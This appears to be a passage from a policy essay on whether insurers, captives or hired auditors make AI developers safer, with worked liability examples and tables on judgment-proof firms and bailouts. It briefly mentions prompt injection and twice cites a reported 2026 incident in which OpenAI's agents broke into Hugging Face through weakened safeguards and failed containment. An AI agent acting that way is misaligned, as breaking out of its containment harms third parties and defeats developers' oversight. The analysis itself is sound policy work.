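Both rival views can accept that courts will hold the developer liable, but courts may often not do so. Victims may not know that an AI system harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. Trout notes that a firm can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for example by destroying records of its negligence, and a self-insured developer gains from doing so just as an insurer would. Buying insurance does not solve this problem, because a liability insurer also has little reason to prevent harm that nobody will have to pay for. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using safety regulation alongside liability is generally best, because parties may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full.

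Advocates of outside insurance mainly argue that developers misjudge their own risks. A developer can know its systems better than any insurer and still be wrong about how likely a disaster is, especially one that has never happened. These advocates also doubt that managers always act in the company's long-term interest. A rare loss may come years after the manager who approved a launch has left, whereas insurance premiums are due every year.

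## The case that an outside insurer adds discipline a developer cannot give itself

An outside insurer has to estimate how likely a developer is to cause a loss before selling it a policy, and the insurer loses money if its estimate is too low. Supporters of outside insurance think this makes the insurer judge the developer's safety more sceptically than the developer would. The insurer can also act on its doubts by charging more, demanding changes or refusing to sell.

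Legal scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the discipline insurers impose on their customers. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued that private insurers already do some of the work of safety regulators and courts, and sometimes do it better. They claimed that insurance can also correct the carelessness that economists often say it causes. Competition gives insurers a reason to reduce risk, according to a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An insurer that finds a cheap way to do so can require customers to adopt it, lower its price and win customers from its rivals.

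### What insurers do, and what a self-insured developer goes without

An insurer starts by underwriting, or deciding whom to cover and at what price. Applicants fill in long questionnaires, and the insurer checks some of the answers, for example by surveying a site before it sells pollution cover. A maker of consumer products has to tell its liability insurer how it designs and inspects them, what quality controls it uses and how much it sells. Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that customers know best which precautions they have taken, but think insurers often know more about how much a precaution reduces risk. An AI insurer could also test the product itself. Trout points out that it is quite cheap to red-team a live AI system, or attack it to find weaknesses, while nobody can do the same to a nuclear power plant. A self-insured developer can run such tests too, and probably knows better where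 to look, but it doesn't have to show the results to an outside insurer that could refuse to cover it.

The insurer then sets a premium, which it can discount for customers who adopt a safety measure. Each customer can then decide whether the measure is worth its cost, whereas a regulator usually has to either require it or not. Insurers in Florida, for example, give discounts to homeowners who install storm shutters or clips that secure the roof in a hurricane. Without an insurer, a developer still saves money by preventing accidents, but it has to work out for itself how much each precaution saves.

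Premiums can restrain a company even when the insurer can't tell how careful it is, because they usually rise with the size of the business. Trout thinks crude premiums of this kind could slow the AI industry's expansion, though they would not reward a developer for taking better precautions.

Insurers can also require a precaution as a condition of cover, without having to price it. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. A self-insured developer can set itself the same rule, but is free to waive it when a launch is running late.

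The threat of losing cover works best on companies that can't operate without it. Trout says AI developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to do business with large companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, major construction projects stalled because lenders often required terrorism cover that had become unavailable or too expensive. The threat is weakest against the richest developers because they can most easily do without insurance.

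Some insurers keep monitoring their customers after selling a policy. Cyber insurers used to rely on yearly questionnaires, but some now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. Car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive. Trout cites an American study which found that safer drivers tended to accept this offer and then became 30% safer still. Those drivers volunteered, so the study is weak evidence of how a company that would rather not be watched would respond. A self-insured developer can observe its own models more closely than any insurer could, but the staff who read the results report to the managers who want to keep the product running.

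After an accident, an insurer can refuse to pay if the customer lied on its application or broke the terms of the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that this keeps applicants honest at little expense, because the insurer needs to look closely only at the few applications that lead to a claim. A self-insured developer loses only part of this discipline. It always pays for its own losses, as a customer does when an insurer refuses a claim, but no outsider with money at stake investigates whether its staff followed the rules.

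Such investigations do not always make anyone safer. Trout reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside experts from telling a customer what they found after an attack, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer's money, but the customer learns less about how to prevent the next attack.

Insurers sometimes also pay for safety research that benefits a whole industry. American car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it has since rated how well cars protect people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, although the institute cannot have caused any of the fall before 1959.

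Rivals can copy a safety breakthrough that a self-insured developer paid for, whereas an insurer that covers several developers gains whenever any of its customers uses the breakthrough. But insurers also have rivals, which can offer a lower price to a customer that another insurer has made safer. Trout accepts that cooperation like the car insurers' is the exception. He expects more safety research where one insurer covers most of an industry, but doubts that even such an insurer would fund entirely new ways of building AI.

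### Why a premium can change behaviour even when it equals the expected loss

In the standard model, a premium equal to the expected loss gives a developer the same incentive as paying for the loss itself. Ben-Shahar and Logue think the premium still helps companies make better-informed choices, because it replaces an uncertain future cost with a known cost now.

The developer in the earlier example has a 1% risk each year of causing $10 billion of harm and could halve that risk for $30 million a year. If it skips the precaution for ten years, it saves $300 million. If it is self-insured, it has about a 90% chance of getting through the decade without an accident. If it buys insurance whose premiums track its expected loss, it pays an extra $500 million over the same ten years, whether or not an accident happens. A company that cared only about expected cost would take the precaution either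 way, but one whose managers look mainly at this year's accounts might take it only if it were insured.

The premium also depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. Suppose the developer thinks its yearly risk is 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. Halving the risk then seems worth only $5 million a year, so a self-insured developer rejects the precaution. An insurer that knows the true figure would lower the premium by $50 million for the same precaution, and an insured developer would take it even if it thought the insurer was wrong.

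An insurer can misjudge the risk too, but it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much. A developer can underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for many years before anything happens to correct its estimate.

However, an optimistic developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would have to pay at least $50 million a year to cover a risk it values at $10 million or less. This is one reason many supporters of outside insurance want to make it compulsory.

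Even a compulsory premium would not correct every bad incentive. A developer may see the risk clearly but neglect safety to reach the market before its rivals. Trout concedes that a premium equal to the expected loss would leave that developer's costs and benefits unchanged. The insurer would then have to rely on its other tools, such as refusing to cover a developer that skips its safety tests.

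### Insurers compared with auditors whom developers hire

A developer could also bear its own losses and hire an outside inspector. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five of these organizations.

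Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that licensed private auditors have a financial reason to be lenient because developers choose and pay them. An auditor that fails too many developers will lose business to one that passes them. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments, and lawmakers turned to private auditors because they thought the government lacked that expertise.

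An insurer can hire the same experts as an auditor, or even the same auditing firm, but it has to pay if they are wrong. It bears that risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer after the first assessment. Weil expects the insurer to reassess the developer after a major change, such as training a much more powerful model or releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

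Supporters of hired auditors point to Underwriters Laboratories, which charges manufacturers to test their electrical products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and that it earned its authority while answering to them. He thinks it can rely on manufacturers' fees today because buyers of electrical products are usually the ones a faulty product would hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust. Many of the people an AI system could harm are neither its users nor its developer's customers, so they can't put the same pressure on the developer.

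The difference between insurers and auditors is smaller than this comparison suggests, because developers choose their insurers too. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect data. If the risk is 1% a year, an insurer that undercharges will probably get through its first decade without paying a claim, like the careless developer in the example. Solvency rules limit the problem by requiring European insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But an insurer that has badly underestimated a new risk may also hold too little capital against it.

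Weil accepts that his argument fails for the most extreme catastrophes. If a disaster would cost far more than the insurer could pay, the insurer has no more at stake than an auditor, and the premium will hardly reflect the risk. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep direct government oversight of the risks they cannot cover.

He also thinks that many precautions prevent both large and extreme losses. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weakened safeguards and a failure of containment made that incident possible, and he expects the same failures to contribute to the worst scenarios. An insurer that made developers fix these failures to avoid ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe that no policy covers.

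### When an insurer's discipline outweighs moral hazard

Trout's model starts with an uninsured developer that may already take too little care. Being insured reduces its care further, and the insurer's efforts then raise it again. Insurance has a net regulatory effect only if the developer ends up closer to the right level of care than it was without insurance.

Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety but spends only $60 million without insurance. Buying insurance tempts it to cut this to $40 million. If the insurer's premiums and conditions then raise spending to $85 million, insurance has improved safety overall. If they raise it only to $50 million, the developer would have been safer without insurance, even though the insurer reversed part of the cut.

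How much an outside insurer could help depends on how poor the developer's incentives already are. Trout points to limited assets, competition, overconfidence and the industry's shared reputation as reasons they may be poor. One serious accident could damage the reputation of every developer, but each may rely on its rivals to protect that reputation. Trout draws mostly on economic theory and does not estimate the size of the net effect.

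Trout also has a commercial interest in the subject. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, develops standards, audits and risk models for insuring AI, according to an article he wrote with two of its founders. He says he completed the research, which the company did not finance, before he joined. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work.

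Trout expects insurers to help most with rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to people who are not the developer's customers. If a chatbot gives its users bad advice, they may leave, so its developer has a reason to fix the problem even without insurance. Outsiders can't punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere. A company can also learn from frequent accidents where its precautions are failing, but it may get no warning of a rare one.

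Insurers also work harder when a single accident could cost them a great deal. They can sell small policies for a new risk and wait to see how many claims arrive, but with a policy that could cost $1 billion, an insurer needs to work out in advance how a disaster might happen. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also cites an experiment in which insurance made people less careless about very unlikely losses than about more likely ones, though it studied individuals, not companies.

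This argument mostly concerns smaller losses than the extreme catastrophes that Weil thinks premiums will hardly reflect, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, while Weil's doubts are about disasters that would cost more than an insurer could pay. Together, their arguments suggest that insurance could improve safety most for accidents costing between about $100 million and $20 billion. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million is near the bottom of that range, and Trout does not expect insurers to offer much more for catastrophic risks unless governments intervene.

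### Whether a captive can replace an outside insurer

A developer that can't buy enough insurance could try to get some of this discipline from a pure captive, its own insurance subsidiary. The captive could hire underwriters, inspect the group's products and charge each division a premium based on its risks. Like an outside insurer's premium, this charge could turn a remote loss into a yearly cost. A manager whose division had to pay $10 million a year for cover would have a reason to try to reduce the bill.

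But the parent company controls the captive and can overrule it if a premium or a safety condition gets in the way of a launch. The premium also stays within the group, as it did in the Clougherty case. If the captive refused a claim, the loss would only move from one part of the group to another.

Trout thinks captives would do little or nothing to correct developers' bad incentives. A captive shares its parent's interests, so he does not expect it to resist overconfidence or the pressure to beat competitors. It also has little reason to fund research that would help rival developers. Ordinary insurers need good financial strength ratings to attract customers, but a captive's only customer is its owner. If the parent wants to take more risk than outsiders think wise, the captive will probably agree and accept a worse rating. He therefore would not let developers use pure captives to satisfy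 an insurance requirement.

The best reply is that captives can buy cover directly from reinsurers, as Trout himself notes. Suppose a developer's captive keeps the first $500 million of any loss and buys reinsurance for the next $1 billion. The reinsurer then has its own money at stake, so it has the same reasons as any other outside insurer to ask questions, set conditions and monitor the developer.

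Investors can also take on part of a captive's risk. As an example of how large companies insure themselves, Trout cites a 2020 report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had turned to catastrophe bonds for earthquake insurance. Investors in these bonds lose money if a specified disaster happens, so they have reason to want a reliable estimate of the risk. But Alphabet's behavior doesn't affect the likelihood of an earthquake, so the example shows that a captive can attract outside money, but not that investors would monitor how a company behaves.

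Outsiders will also pay most attention to the losses they might have to cover. The reinsurer in the example has little reason to worry about a $50 million accident unless it could have been much worse. If the captive keeps the whole risk, no reinsurer examines it. And reinsurers may be as reluctant as other insurers to cover catastrophic harm from AI.

State regulators provide a weaker check. A commissioner like Vermont's mainly checks whether the captive can meet its obligations, and does not lose money if an accident happens. A captive that promises to pay no more than $100 million could satisfy the regulator without anyone examining the developer's risk of causing a $10 billion disaster. If that disaster happened, the victims would have to recover any losses above $100 million from the developer's own assets.

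## The case that limited liability leaves a self-insured developer short of the full risk

A self-insured developer may know its systems better than any insurer and still take too little care, because it can lose no more than its assets. This objection applies even to a well-managed company that estimates its risks perfectly.

### How a limit on assets changes the calculation

In the standard model, society wants to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus expected harm. Now let A be the most that the developer can lose. Under strict liability, its own expected cost is:

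x + p(x)min(h, A)

The term min(h, A) is the smaller of h and A. If A is at least as large as h, the developer's total equals society's, and the developer takes the right amount of care. If A is smaller, the developer's total depends on A instead of h.

The developer stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own expected loss. If it has $4 billion to lose and could cause $10 billion of harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about $2.50 of harm. In his 1986 paper, Shavell proved that under strict liability a party with few enough assets takes no care at all, and that above this level, care rises with assets.

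The precaution in the earlier example costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution therefore lowers the developer's expected yearly loss by 0.5% of what the developer has to lose. Since 0.5% of $6 billion is $30 million, a developer with less than $6 billion to lose does not take the precaution.

| Most the developer can lose | Yearly saving from the precaution | Takes it? | Yearly profit it needs, before care and accident costs |
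|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | No | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | No | $40 million |
| $6 billion | $30 million | Indifferent | $60 million |
| $8 billion | $40 million | Yes | $70 million |
| $10 billion or more | $50 million | Yes | $80 million |

The last column concerns the activity level. Even with the precaution, the business costs society $80 million a year in care and expected harm. A developer with $8 billion in assets takes the precaution, but its own costs are only $70 million, so it would run the business even if it earned $75 million. A developer therefore needs more assets to choose the right scale than to choose the right level of care.

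The $6 billion threshold is also the loss that an insured developer had to retain before the precaution was worth its cost. A shortage of assets has the same effect on care as insurance at a flat premium. A developer with $4 billion in assets effectively gets $6 billion of free cover from its victims. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes being judgment-proof as moral hazard under a different name, with the public bearing the cost.

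Limited assets discourage some precautions even more strongly. Suppose a shutdown system would halve the harm from an accident, from $10 billion to $5 billion, without making the accident less likely. It would save society $50 million a year but save a developer with $4 billion in assets nothing, because the accident would bankrupt the developer either way. Weil makes the same point about AI companies in *Your AI Breaks It?*, arguing that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to care how much larger the harm might be.

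Under the negligence rule, a developer that takes the precaution pays only its $30 million cost, while one that doesn't expects to lose 1% of its assets each year. The precaution is worth its cost to any developer with more than $3 billion, including the one with $4 billion. But the rule has this effect only if a court would find it negligent to skip the precaution. Weil argues that under current law, AI developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions, and that courts are unlikely to ask whether it was reasonable to train and release the model at all.

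### When having few assets encourages care

Shavell's model treats care as effort that does not use up the party's money, but AI developers mostly spend cash on care, for example on salaries and computing time. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, a party at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care or too little, and that care does not always rise with wealth.

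This happens because victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on care. If an accident would take everything the company has, and the chance of an accident is p, a dollar of care costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average, because it would have lost that dollar anyway with probability p.

For example, suppose an accident has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $6 million precaution would reduce that chance to 45%. The precaution prevents only $5 million of expected harm, so a rich company would refuse it. A company with $99 million expects to lose $49.5 million without the precaution. With it, the company spends $6 million and has a 45% chance of losing the remaining $93 million, for a total expected cost of $47.85 million. The company therefore takes a precaution that costs more than it is worth to society.

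For rare accidents, this effect almost disappears. In the $10 billion example, the chance of an accident is 0.5% once the developer has taken the precaution, so the saving is 0.5% of $30 million, or $150,000 a year. That lowers the threshold from $6 billion to $5.97 billion. Trout therefore expects the effect to offset little of the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic risks. He adds that it applies only to precautions that make accidents less likely, not to those that make them smaller.

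### What a developer really has to lose

In the model, A is both what the owners lose and what the victims can collect. For a real company, these amounts can be very different, and the owners' loss is the one that determines how careful they want the company to be.

The lowest estimate of A is the company's liquidation value, what its property would fetch if it closed and sold everything. This may be small for an AI start-up. Trout notes that most of a start-up's assets are algorithms, brands and the knowledge of its staff, which are harder to sell than data centres. Employees can also leave for a competitor, because California does not enforce contracts that forbid it. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

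The market value of a company's shares is usually much higher, because it includes expected future profits, which shareholders also lose if the company fails. Victims may collect some of this value too, if creditors take over the company and keep it running.

A company can also raise money after an accident by selling new shares, but only if the business is still worth more than the damages. Suppose it owes $20 billion in damages and would otherwise be worth $60 billion. Investors could put in $20 billion in return for a third of the company, leaving the old shareholders with shares worth $40 billion. But if the accident had reduced that value to $15 billion, nobody would put in $20 billion, because even the whole company would be worth less than that.

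Debt reduces what the owners have to lose, and pledging assets to lenders reduces what victims can collect. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of data centres, $7 billion of loans and $10 billion of damages to pay. Its owners had only $3 billion to lose, whatever the terms of the loans. If the loans are unsecured, the lenders and victims share the $10 billion in proportion to what each is owed, and the victims receive about $5.9 billion. If the developer pledged the data centres to the lenders, the lenders take their $7 billion first and the victims receive $3 billion.

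Companies can also use subsidiaries to shield assets. A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so limited liability protects it too. If a technology group ran its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets, victims might be unable to reach the rest of the group's money. Courts sometimes hold the parent liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. But a group that expects its other assets to be safe has less reason to be careful.

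Setting money aside does not raise the limit on what a developer can lose. If a developer with $4 billion puts $1 billion into a reserve or a pure captive, the group still has $4 billion to lose and still rejects the $30 million precaution. A reserve can, however, stop the company from spending the money before victims need it. A developer that starts with $4 billion and loses $1 billion a year will have only $1 billion after three years. If it had locked $2 billion in a captive, that $2 billion would still be there, although the developer would have needed new funding after two years. This protects victims only if the parent can't take the money back. Raising the limit requires someone outside the group to put money at risk, as a reinsurer does when it covers part of a captive's losses.

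### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He chose that amount because it is about the most commercial insurers could cover for one company. His figures come mainly from the first half of 2025.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Company value | Trout's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Hundreds of billions each | Low trillions each | Could pay |
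| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024 | $300 billion | Might have to raise the money |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion | More able to pay than most start-ups |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion | About $60 billion | Probably insolvent unless it could raise the money |
| Scale AI | About $900 million | About $13 billion | Probably insolvent |
| Mistral | About $30 million | About $6 billion | Probably insolvent |

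Trout's assessment of xAI rests partly on the fortune of its owner, Elon Musk, which Trout put at $374 billion. But limited liability means that Musk would not have to pay xAI's victims himself, so his wealth would help them only if he chose to put more money into the company to save it. For companies such as Alphabet, Trout also counts the assets of the whole group, which assumes that victims could collect from the parent company.

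The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, about 29 times the figure Trout used. A $20 billion liability would have been a third of the company's value in early 2025 but would now be little more than 1%. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the share sale raised about $81 billion. Even if none of the new money went to Anthropic, it could probably pay $20 billion without asking investors for more, although it may have promised much of its cash to suppliers.

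OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not yet listed its shares. It had raised $60 billion by late 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to how much it has left. Trout cites a report that OpenAI's projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. The large technology groups passed the test so easily in 2025 that they would fail it now only if they had since lost most of their wealth. A start-up the size Mistral was in 2025 would still fail.

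On this test, limited liability is now mainly a problem for smaller developers. But the test uses the limit of the insurance market, not the harm an AI system could cause. For an accident above that limit, even Anthropic might have to rely on the value of its shares.

### Whether share value would survive a catastrophe

Share value is an unreliable source of compensation because it can change quickly even without an accident. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing. By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If the number of shares stayed the same, the company's value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in around two weeks.

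A catastrophe would probably reduce the value of the company that caused it just when it needed to raise money. It might hurt other developers too. Trout compares a possible AI disaster to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, which brought a public and regulatory backlash against the whole industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. If governments responded similarly to an AI disaster, investors might be unwilling to rescue any developer, and rivals might not have the money to buy its assets.

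This would be bad for victims, but would not necessarily make the developer less careful. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion causes $500 billion of harm, and the accident reduces its value to $350 billion even before it pays damages. The victims can collect at most $350 billion, so the company is judgment-proof for at least $150 billion of the harm. Yet its shareholders lose the whole $1.75 trillion, more than three times the harm.

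Weil's claim that judgments above a company's liquidation value "deter nothing" is too strong if the owners would also lose a valuable business. But the loss of share value is a crude substitute for liability, because it does not rise in step with the harm. A $500 billion accident might destroy the company as completely as a $1 trillion one, which would leave the owners no reason to pay for precautions that only reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion. A developer may also lose much of its value because of a rival's accident, which its own precautions cannot prevent.

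### The largest harms and the race between developers

No AI developer's shares could plausibly be worth enough to cover the worst accidents. Friedman compares a possible AI catastrophe to Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He concludes that no single AI company could pay for harm on this scale. Anthropic's $131 billion has since slightly exceeded the damage from Katrina, but $16 trillion is about nine times the company's value after its first day of trading. Weil uses the same figure for the pandemic and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

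A developer's expected liability for the most extreme outcomes is close to zero, however rich it is. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser disaster could still leave the courts unable to function.

Trout nevertheless concludes that being judgment-proof is not the main problem with developers' incentives. He asks whether Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He guesses that they would not, because they are in a race that they think will decide the future of humanity, though he presents this as an intuition about two people.

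A calculation makes his conclusion more plausible. Suppose a safety delay would reduce a developer's chance of a ruinous accident by half a percentage point but increase its chance of falling behind its rivals and failing by one percentage point. If the owners lose everything in both cases, the delay increases their expected loss whether the company is worth $4 billion or $1.75 trillion, because a higher valuation increases both losses by the same proportion.

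Weil and Trout also have different sizes of accident in mind. Trout asks whether developers could pay as much as an insurer could, because he wants to know how much insurance would improve their incentives. A developer that could pay as much as an insurer can still bear only a small share of the total risk it creates. That share depends on how likely the very largest accidents are.

Suppose a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a separate, much smaller chance of causing $16 trillion of harm. The table shows how much of the total expected harm the developer bears.

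| Yearly risk of the $16 trillion accident | Total expected harm per year | Developer's expected loss per year | Share it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | $116 million | About $102 million | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $260 million | About $118 million | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.7 billion | $275 million | 16% |

If the chance of the extreme accident is one in a million, Trout can reasonably treat limited assets as a minor problem for the richest developers. If it is one in ten thousand, the developer ignores more than four-fifths of the risk, even though it could easily pay for the $10 billion accident. Nobody has the data to tell which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation probably overstates the share of the risk that a real developer would bear, because it assumes that the company keeps its full value until the accident and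 that courts always hold it liable.

### How an expected rescue lowers the stakes

A developer has still less to lose if it expects the government to rescue it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments can't credibly promise not to bail out a critical industry or help the victims of a major disaster. Economists call the resulting loss of incentive "charity hazard". Trout's later work gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when some banks were too big for governments to let fail.

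The prospect of a government rescue reduces care in the same way as a reduction in A. A developer with $8 billion to lose would take the $30 million precaution in the earlier example. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would step in after an accident and save half of that money for its shareholders. Its expected loss then falls to $6 billion, and the precaution only just pays for itself. If the developer puts the chance of a rescue above 50%, it will not take the precaution.

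A rescue does not have this effect if the government keeps the company running but lets its shareholders lose everything. The shareholders then have as much reason to prevent an accident as they would if the company closed. Government payments to victims weaken that incentive only if they reduce what the company has to pay. Trout also mentions less obvious forms of public help, such as emergency services, cheap loans and favourable contracts. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, though Trout's brief look at the case suggests that they received little lasting help.

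Trout thinks a rescue of AI developers is becoming more likely because American governments of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. Friedman suggests that keeping a failing developer afloat might be better than letting it collapse, because its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor, or the failure could interrupt important safety research. He raises this as a problem in designing a liability scheme, but the same argument might persuade a government to rescue a developer.

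A disaster could also turn the public against the AI industry, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. Trout notes that a bailout becomes less likely as a regulatory backlash becomes more likely, so developers cannot count on a rescue. But the companies most likely to be rescued are probably the largest, which also pass the $20 billion test. A small start-up may be unable to pay its victims, but it has little reason to expect a bailout.

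## Whether insurers can judge and price the safety of an AI developer

An outside insurer can make a developer more careful only if it can tell careful developers from careless ones, or at least knows which precautions to demand. If it can do neither, a developer that insures itself loses little outside pressure to be careful. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) predict that AI insurers will do badly at both, based on the history of cyber insurance.

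### What cyber insurers failed to learn

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of people's personal data. Many of the people affected sued, and insurers began selling cover for the lawsuits. According to a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market for this insurance, because it believed insurers would find out which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them.

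The cyber-insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers did little to improve security. Insurers had poor data from the start, because companies rarely had to report an attack unless it exposed personal information. The data they collected soon went out of date, because attackers changed their methods as their targets improved their defences. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

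Insurers also found it hard to judge individual customers. Most relied on long questionnaires about security practices instead of testing a customer's computers. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical test might have found the gap, but brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insisted on thorough tests risked losing business to rivals.

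Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A retailer that spent an extra $1 million on security would pay much the same premium as before, so its insurance gave it little reason to spend the money.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the customer had in place. This can leave both insurers and customers short of information, and an insurer that has paid hundreds of claims may still not know which safeguards prevent attacks.

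Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI. Companies can keep many AI failures secret, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malicious code. Few insurers employ people who can assess an AI system, and experts agree on little about how to make one safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are public and may be frequent enough for insurers to model.

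Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability will do enough, with or without insurance, so instead of relying on insurers they want governments to require companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests.

### How accurate an insurer's tests would have to be

The earlier example of a $30 million precaution suggests that an insurer needs quite good, though not perfect, information to encourage care. An insurer covering the whole $10 billion loss expects to pay $50 million a year for a developer that takes the precaution and $100 million for one that doesn't. If half of developers take the precaution and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone $75 million to break even.

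Now suppose the insurer has a test that correctly identifies either kind of developer 80% of the time. Of the developers that pass, 80% are careful, so the insurer charges each of them $60 million. It charges each of those that fail $90 million. A careful developer will sometimes fail and a careless one will sometimes pass, so on average the careful developer pays $66 million and the careless one $84 million. Taking the precaution saves a developer only $18 million in premiums on average, which is less than the precaution costs.

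| Accuracy of the test | Premium after passing | Premium after failing | Average saving from the precaution | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | $75 million | $75 million | Nothing | No |
| 60% | $70 million | $80 million | $2 million | No |
| 80% | $60 million | $90 million | $18 million | No |
| 90% | $55 million | $95 million | $32 million | Yes |
| 100% | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

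The developer receives a share (2a − 1)² of the true saving, where a is the accuracy of the test. The test has to be right about 89% of the time before this precaution pays for itself. An equally effective precaution costing only $1 million would be worth taking even with the 60% test, so a weak test can still encourage cheap precautions.

A self-insured developer that could pay for the whole accident would save $50 million. One with only $4 billion to lose would save $20 million, slightly more than it would with full insurance from an insurer whose test was 80% accurate. Insurance based on a mediocre test can therefore give even a judgment-proof developer less reason to take care than it would have without insurance.

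### What a crude premium can do

Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price each developer's technology, but he argues that they can still price the industry as a whole. He cites cyber insurers' loss ratios, or claims as a share of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. Cyber insurance averaged 32.4% in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack that year. The average rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to working from home during the pandemic. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation if ransomware claims began to surge in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff report. Still, loss ratios have since returned to their earlier levels.

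An insurer could charge careful and careless companies the same premium and still collect enough to pay its claims, so a healthy loss ratio doesn't show that careful customers pay less. Trout makes this distinction too, and his main argument for crude premiums is that they could slow the industry's expansion.

The effect of a flat premium depends on what the developer would have paid without insurance. In the earlier example, a developer with $4 billion to lose would run a careless business that earned $60 million a year, because it expected to lose only $40 million a year in accidents. It would close the business if it had to buy full cover at a flat premium of $100 million. Closing it would be a good result, because even a careful version of the business would cost society $80 million a year. But the same premium would also close a business that earned $90 million, which would be worth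 running with the precaution. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole accident already counts the full expected harm, so a flat premium would not improve its decisions about how much business to do.

A premium based on a rough measure also has to rise with the activity that creates the risk. Cyber insurers use revenue as their measure, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer was involved. A premium based on revenue would have risen little, if at all, with the number or danger of such tests.

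### Requiring precautions without pricing them

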